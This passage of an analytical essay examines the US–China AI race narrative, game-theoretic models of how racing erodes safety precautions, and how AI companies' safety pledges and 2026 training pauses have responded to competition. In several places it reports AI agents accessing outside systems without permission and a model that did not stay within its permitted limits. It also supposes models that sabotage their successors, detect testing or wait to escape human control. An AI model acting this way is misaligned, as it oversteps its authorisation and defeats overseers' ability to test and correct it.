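|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fewer limits on areas such as facial recognition | Freedom to develop products |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Defence contracts, including one for $249 million in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
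| Marc Andreessen, investor | No AI safety regulation | Higher returns on investments |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Tighter export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | Fewer copyright restrictions | Cheaper training data |

The contracts are on record, but the other gains are inferences from each promoter's line of work. The companies also asked for different things. Export controls hurt chipmakers and help Anthropic, while a larger Pentagon budget mostly helps firms that sell to the military. The industry had no single plan and didn't need one if the argument worked for everyone. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

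The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During these years, Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The timing suggests that such warnings helped, but the budget might have grown anyway. Russia invaded Ukraine and ChatGPT appeared in the same period, and either could have persuaded generals to ask for more. This kind of history can show that people who promoted the belief in a race asked for certain policies and often got them, but it provides much weaker evidence that the policies would have failed without that belief.

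Funding also doesn't reliably predict what people conclude. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded work at CSET and RAND, which according to an article in Transformer were two of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's views. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as disclosed in the article.

### Why a measured lead does not reassure

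Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by months, yet many Americans feel that China is about to win. On a trip to Washington in 2026, several people told Qian that a bigger lead would make the country more comfortable with pacing. Nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big a lead would be enough, and she concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was as big as possible.

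Her explanation is that people judge the lead by much more than tests of models. She identifies six perceptions, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about what comes out of it (commercial success, worldwide use of China's downloadable models, and the spread of AI through the economy). China's advantages in what goes into AI suggest that it will speed up later. Its advantages in what comes out make it seem that frontier models are the only thing America is good at, so America must keep its lead there.

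For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and training and running AI uses a great deal of it. Qian replies that China has less electricity per person and that industry consumes almost two thirds of the supply. More importantly, electricity is useless for AI without chips. Suppose a Chinese company has power for 100,000 advanced chips but can get only 20,000. Doubling its power supply wouldn't let it run any more of them. Cheap power helps the company use less efficient chips, but Qian thinks this can't make up for the missing advanced ones.

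Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, takes electricity more seriously than Qian does. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. Wang estimates that America leads by six to nine months and has about seven times as much computing capacity, and he agrees that chips are China's main constraint. But he thinks China would have almost every other advantage if it overcame that constraint. The two writers differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Qian asks whether China could soon exploit an American slowdown, and it probably could not. It might be able to if the slowdown lasted long enough for China to build up its chip industry.

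People who worry about talent point to prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas. These figures are a good answer to the fear of a mass return, but a weaker one to the other part of the worry, that DeepSeek succeeded with people trained in China, because the study followed only researchers who had already left. Qian can respond that the leading Chinese laboratories are small. DeepSeek, for example, had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

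Qian thinks people who make these arguments mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole picture. The American reaction to the 2017 plan fits the first mistake, because the State Council described where it wanted to be in 2030 and many Americans took this as a prediction. She thinks such mistakes persist because people are anxious about losing and seize on evidence that confirms their fear. That may well explain why the belief persists despite good news, but anxious people are sometimes right, so each of the six perceptions still has to be checked against the facts.

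### What the promoters' interests do and don't show

Palantir's defence contracts are a good reason to check what Karp says about China against evidence from China, but they don't show that he is wrong. Nvidia and Beijing have the opposite interest, since Nvidia earns more if Washington worries less about selling chips to Chinese buyers, and Beijing benefits if Americans think China is harmless.

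People who profit from the belief may also hold it sincerely, as Transformer acknowledges. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. These investments don't show that he talked up a race to enrich himself, since someone who honestly expected superintelligence within a few years would probably make the same ones. They are also weak evidence of his views on China, because data centres pay off if American companies keep building them, whatever Beijing does.

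Senior Chinese figures, including the state security minister, also speak of a rivalry, so American lobbyists did not invent it. Amadori and colleagues mention reports that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets or become bargaining chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and the risks are real, but questions the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage.

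The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank hawkish on China, argued in July that Beijing knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. On this view, Americans would obey any new rules, and Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China did. This is the hardest reply for the critics to answer. It does not depend on the belief that China is racing to superintelligence, because a rival that wanted only to catch up would have the same incentive.

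Beijing's refusal to welcome an American slowdown counts somewhat against this account. But people who accept the argument would still oppose slowing down even if they learned that China was not racing. To change their minds, a critic would have to show that China would keep to an agreement, or that the United States could slow down safely whether or not China did.

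## Why a race would reward carelessness: the formal models

Believing in a race raises existential risk only if rivalry makes developers less careful. Game theorists have built simple mathematical models of how that could happen. These models help identify which facts would make a race dangerous and how much each would matter, but they contain no evidence about China or any company.

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Most later models build on it.

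### A race between a leader and a follower

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

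Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows both capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than D below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, a follower that just overtakes has a safety of almost s − D, and this is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times what that outcome is worth to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

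s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e.

The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as the leader's safety is at most D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without showing these steps.

With a capability gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader would lose if it tried a safety of 0.7, because the follower could then win with a safety of just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.35. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

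The follower never wins in these examples, so its own AI causes no disasters. The danger comes from what it would do if the leader were more careful.

Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. But when enmity is below 1, there are other equilibria. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could settle on any safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, with the follower 0.3 below it. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these equilibria and don't discuss the rest. Their choice is reasonable because both teams are better off when the winner is safer.

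A later model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) independently supports this choice. It adds luck to the race and has only one equilibrium when capabilities are public. As the amount of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches D/e. Two real teams could still get stuck at a less safe equilibrium, so D/e is the best they can reach without an agreement, rather than a forecast.

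### The weight of skill and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum to estimate the risk of a race before anyone knows who will lead it. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution helps a team ten times as much as having the highest possible capability rather than the lowest if the maximum is 0.1, but only a tenth as much if it is 10.

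When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent if the maximum capability is 1 and about 10 percent if it is 10. When capability hardly matters, no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks gains little speed, though they think the size of that gain depends largely on the technology itself.

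Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, the risk under public information rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case mainly the weaker teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. If the maximum capability is 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

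The model can also help show whether fear of China adds anything to the competition among American companies. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally hostile to each other. If enmity varies, each rival has its own D/e, and the leader's safety cannot exceed the lowest of them. Suppose an American rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4, which gives 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1, which gives 0.6. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5 because of the American rival, and would do the same if the Chinese team did not exist. If the Chinese team closed the gap to 0.4, the leader's safety would fall to 0.4.

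Nobody knows how to convert a lag of four months or a year into a value of D, so we can't use the model to determine which of these cases is closer to reality.

### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. They compared three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. By their formulas, two teams face these risks of disaster:

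| What teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble when it is weak, while one that knows every team's capability will gamble when a rival is close. When skill matters a great deal, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public information about capability is more dangerous than private information.

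In the model, ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the table's last column. The claim in the paper's summary that more information increases the danger is therefore only partly true.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found a more important exception by dropping the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, the leading team is more likely to win but can still lose, and the size of its advantage depends on a number they call decisiveness. A team that leads by 0.3 has a 57 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 82 percent if it is 5 and 95 percent if it is 10.

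Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a team that gives up some safety may lose anyway. It has the greatest effect on teams that know they are closely matched, since they would otherwise give up the most safety. As luck matters more, weak teams that know only their own capability also become more careful, but more slowly, and they win more often. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous above a decisiveness of about 6.

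The case for secrecy is weak in that example even without luck. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. After Sputnik, the Americans knew they were slightly behind and rushed to catch up, launching their own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979, and no rival raced to match it. These cases don't test the model, and the first is an awkward example because the researchers admit that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

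They also warn that hype can make a race more dangerous by convincing people that progress is fast and certain. Their example was excitement about language models, at a time when experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Many forecasts now predict it much sooner. By the same reasoning, developers who are more confident that extra effort will bring success have more reason to cut corners, whether or not their confidence is justified.

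### What the RAND model adds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.

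If its rival stays at the baseline, a country gains from accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the improvement in its chance of winning times the value of coming first rather than second. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the expected payoffs depend on c as follows:

| Choices | If c is 1 | If c is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
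| Only one accelerates | 7.2 for that country, 4.8 for the other | 6.2 for that country, 3.8 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to people who want to race to AGI. When c is 2, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each country prefers the baseline if its rival stays there too, but still accelerates if its rival does.

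The difference between the games matters for policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back means little unless something punishes a country for breaking it. In an assurance game, countries that trust each other's promises have no reason to break their own, so their beliefs about each other are crucial.

Accelerating in response to a rival makes sense in this model partly because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second country to accelerate adds no further risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the second game above, suppose that acceleration by both countries subtracts 4 from each one's payoff instead of 2. A country whose rival accelerates would then do better by holding back, which gives it 3.8, than by accelerating too, which gives it 3.

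In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI, and both earn money from ordinary AI along the way. Holding back is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because these earnings then matter more. If both countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate, the threat that one will accelerate permanently if the other cheats can keep both holding back.

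But the temptation to cheat grows as AGI comes closer, and companies often earn more by releasing better products sooner. A country also can't punish a rival for cheating unless it can detect it.

### If safety does not always cost speed

All these models depend on the assumption that safety trades off against speed. In an online discussion of the 2013 model, *ai arms race*, one participant objected that an AI needs some safety to be useful in the real world. A company could hardly sell an AI agent that sometimes deleted its customers' files.

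If no team can go below a safety level of 0.2, the fully hostile follower in the first example can no longer drop all its precautions, and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But this minimum helps only with faults that make a product useless. An AI that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control might satisfy its customers, so developers could still gain speed by skipping the work needed to detect such behaviour.

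Precautions may also slow development less than the model assumes. If each unit of safety reduces capability by only half a unit, the leader can take twice as many precautions for the same loss of capability, so in the fully hostile example the risk of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. If precautions don't slow development at all, every team takes all of them. Abraham and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, in which a hasty developer has minor accidents that turn the public against AI and stall the developer's progress. If this happened often enough, the careful country would be more likely to finish first.

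Advanced AI may also help researchers control its successors, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the arguments for speed. But this work would take time and computing power that the developer could otherwise use to stay ahead, so in a close race the developer would still be tempted to skip it.

### If more than one developer can win

Enmity depends partly on how much the loser keeps. Two companies that can both make money from powerful AI have less reason to fear coming second than two countries that each expect the winner to dominate the loser. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader takes every precaution. In RAND's model, the gain from accelerating also disappears as the payoff for coming second approaches that for coming first. People who doubt that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage should therefore expect a less dangerous race.

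The risk rises, however, if the loser also finishes its own AI. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both teams build their systems as planned and the risks of failure are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 18 percent.

The teams might also become less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the outcome. When fully hostile teams know nothing about their capabilities and both teams' precautions matter equally, each team chooses half as much safety as in the original version, unless it would have chosen full safety there. This is because half the effect of a team's precautions now comes only if it loses, and a fully hostile team places no value on a rival's success.

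A large lead may also be less reassuring in a race that unfolds over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when countries use a new technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back from using the unsafe technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. This is the opposite of the D/e result, where a larger lead always allows more safety. An American policy that widened the lead over China could therefore increase the risk if the two countries were hostile enough.

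A policy can also change both the lead and the enmity. If it widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to about 0.51, even by the original formula.

### If a disaster does not affect everyone equally

In the 2013 model, a fully hostile team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Most governments would presumably rather lose a race than see humanity die out. If both teams value a disaster at −1 instead of 0, the leader's safety doubles, just as it would if enmity were halved. In the fully hostile example, safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

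Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explore this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two countries that can either pause work on superintelligence or race to it. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays little part, their formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome if the harm of a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory. Above about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. Between these values the countries are in an assurance game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice.

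These thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Doubling its measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and two of its contributors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But whatever the exact thresholds, a government that fears a catastrophe enough has a selfish reason to hold back.

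In the D/e result, the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity and fear of disaster. If the follower is unafraid, even a leader that is terrified of losing control can't take more precautions without losing the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about countries that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that autocracies may mind less, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. They find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Behavior in war is not strong evidence of how much autocracies would mind a loss of control, because that would threaten their rulers as well as their soldiers.

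A disaster that harmed only the country that caused it would give the follower a reason to wait. If the follower could expect a payoff of 0.5 after the leader's AI failed, the leader's safety in the fully hostile example would rise from 0.3 to about 0.53. An accident at a single data centre might harm only one country, but the model's assumption of shared harm is more realistic for an AI that nobody can stop. Such an AI would also threaten countries outside the race, and the model leaves out their losses.

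### If rivals share what they know about safety

The model doesn't include a team that discovers a safety technique and gives it to its rivals. If the technique makes every further precaution slow teams down less, sharing it raises the leader's safety, as shown earlier. A safeguard that causes no slowdown itself, but leaves other precautions as slow as before, may not help at all.

Suppose that the gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and both teams receive a safeguard that adds 0.2 to their safety at no cost. Before the safeguard, the leader's total safety was 0.6. If the leader kept all its other precautions and rose to 0.8, the follower could overtake with just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore drops other precautions until its total is back at 0.6, so the teams gain speed from the safeguard but no safety.

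In a fully hostile race, sharing the same safeguard would reduce the risk from 70 to 50 percent, because the follower has no other precautions left to drop. Sharing a safeguard could therefore help most between bitter enemies, although they are the least likely to share one. In the milder race, the teams would get the full benefit only if they also agreed not to cut their other precautions.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a different exchange, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is within certain limits.

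## What competition has done to safety practice since 2025

Formal models predict that developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close. Since 2025, the behaviour of American AI companies has only partly fit this prediction. One of the most safety-conscious companies weakened its main written promise, but the two leading companies also stopped training runs and held models back. They rarely give China as the reason for either. Investors, customers and competition with other American companies could explain much of this behaviour.

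### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. The original version required the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

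Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the second list alone. An appendix sets out what it promises in relation to competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
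| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | To match or exceed these competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
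| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's working definition of "highly capable" is demanding. The model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on competitors. The appendix contains no promise for the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Suppose a company in Hangzhou is about to finish a model as capable as Anthropic's and has published nothing about its safety. Anthropic no longer has a clear lead, and it has no strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so neither of the appendix's two promises to delay applies. The same would be true if the company were in California, because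 the appendix refers only to "competitors".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop but still can. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke a promise. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and outsiders have to trust its judgement.

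Anthropic's main argument for the change closely resembles the formal models. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. No rival had forced Anthropic to change its policy by February 2026, and the company did so because of what it expected rivals to do.

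In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. One example was a RAND security standard meant to keep the world's most capable hackers from stealing a model. RAND says meeting that standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

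The post does not name China. The RAND standard is presumably meant to stop Chinese state hackers, among others, but China could steal American models without racing to superintelligence. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express lists OpenAI, xAI and Google as competitors. The best-supported causes are therefore American rivals and the absence of rules that would bind them as well as Anthropic.

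Anthropic was also under pressure from a large customer, the Pentagon. On the day the new policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the company's limits on military use. Apart from the timing, that dispute had little to do with the policy. It concerned domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, while the policy covers when Anthropic may train and release a model.

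Anthropic's weaker promise does not prove that it became less careful. The company said that its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had been affordable, and it committed to maintaining or improving them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around these safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic assessed its own work, and this goal may have been easier to meet than the ones that would have required a pause.

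### Similar conditions at other companies

Other leading developers had already made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

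These conditions apply to rivals of any nationality, but Chinese companies could easily trigger OpenAI's. They publish many of the best open models, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. If one of these models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, OpenAI could argue that its own refusals of such requests now prevent less harm. It could argue this whether or not the Chinese company was trying to reach superintelligence first, or even to compete with OpenAI.

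Competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how recruitment can do this. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also acknowledges that commercial competition can drive standards down. Recruitment gives companies a reason to adopt practices that researchers notice and care about, but it would give them less reason to accept a costly delay that nobody outside the company hears about.

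### China as an argument against regulation

China's influence is much easier to see in arguments about regulation. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and according to Transformer, the release prompted new calls for deregulation. R1 gave opponents of regulation a vivid example, though it can hardly have caused the revocation. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's later announcement that it was determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

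The argument returned in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for pacing drew public attention to the risk of extinction. Trump resisted calls to slow down and insisted that America was leading China and would stay ahead. The economics blog Noahpinion wrote that the main argument against pacing was the fear that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. Some who made this argument feared a superintelligence under Chinese control more than superintelligence in general, while others thought a slowdown was futile because China would never join it.

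As with the industry's earlier lobbying, the rules might have failed even if nobody had mentioned China. The argument about China has also not stopped California, New York and the European Union from starting to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It may have mattered more in Washington, where Anthropic complained that competitiveness had taken priority over safety.

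Fear of China could therefore have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's change of policy. If the fear helped prevent federal rules, each company had to worry that its American rivals would not take burdensome precautions, and Anthropic gave this worry as a reason for promising less. A federal rule would have bound OpenAI and xAI too, though not DeepSeek. But Anthropic mentioned the political climate as only one of several reasons and did not say how much of that climate it attributed to China.

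### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their most advanced work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its September statement *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

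In late September OpenAI also suspended most training and testing that let its most capable models use software tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that depended on its own models rather than a rival's progress. These decisions are better evidence of care than a written policy, because the companies gave up time and, in one case, a product.

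The pauses are consistent with the formal models, in which a leader can take some precautions if the follower is far enough behind. If the best Chinese models were about four months behind, a two-week pause would use up only about an eighth of the lead. American rivals were much closer, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some work in August, so each lost less ground by pausing. OpenAI also moved much of the freed computing power to other AI models. A six-month pause by one company while its closest American rival carried on would be much harder to reconcile with the formal models.

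The incidents also gave the companies commercial reasons to stop. Neither a bank that uses an AI agent nor the bank's insurer wants the agent to break into another company's computers. A pause after a public incident may therefore show only that a company was protecting its reputation. Stopping because of a danger that customers could not see would be better evidence of caution.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is closer to such a test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and customers gain little directly from it. But two weeks is a short time to find out whether a model would sabotage its successor, especially if it can detect when people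 are testing it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the pace that AI now makes possible to driving at 200 miles per hour instead of 60, and said Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90. By that comparison, the slowdown gives up only part of the acceleration, and Anthropic is still moving 50% faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

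### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Legal experts expect the listing to make caution harder. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita on what might happen if the company had to decide whether to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests.

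An independent trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Tallarita thinks the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust's control in a dispute of this kind. Employees might otherwise be expected to speak up for safety, but they hold an estimated $232 billion in equity.

So far this is a prediction. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait only 11 days after the listing, which is slight evidence against the prediction, although shareholders had had little time to complain. The pressure would also be almost the same without Chinese AI, because an investor who loses money when a model comes out two months late cares little whether the customers went to Google or to DeepSeek.

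### Calls for a slowdown

The companies had called for caution before these pauses. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It declined to pause alone because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said any credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Its reasoning therefore applied to every American laboratory near the frontier as well as to foreign rivals.

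OpenAI and Anthropic both published calls for a slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings within the same fortnight (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). The Inquirer, however, describes OpenAI as arguing that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should decide the rules. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, the timing led observers to connect Anthropic's warnings with its valuation. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he does not think the call was genuine.

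Later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, critics called the signatories naive about China, suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their employers, and asked why the companies did not stop work they controlled.

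The letter is fairly good evidence that many people who build frontier models think the pace is too fast, but weaker evidence of what their employers will do. Noahpinion argues that the companies must be sincere, because a joint slowdown would let upstart competitors catch up. But a government-enforced slowdown might hold back the upstarts too. According to the same blog, researchers and founders feel that somebody else will build the technology if they stop, and that they have to win so that the safest AI becomes dominant. This belief can apply to a rival laboratory in San Francisco as easily as to one in Hangzhou.

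### How Chinese companies compare

American companies whose precautions depend on their rivals need to know how careful Chinese developers are. The AI Safety Index is one of the few comparisons that cover both countries. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The institute combined the grades into an overall mark for each company.

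| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
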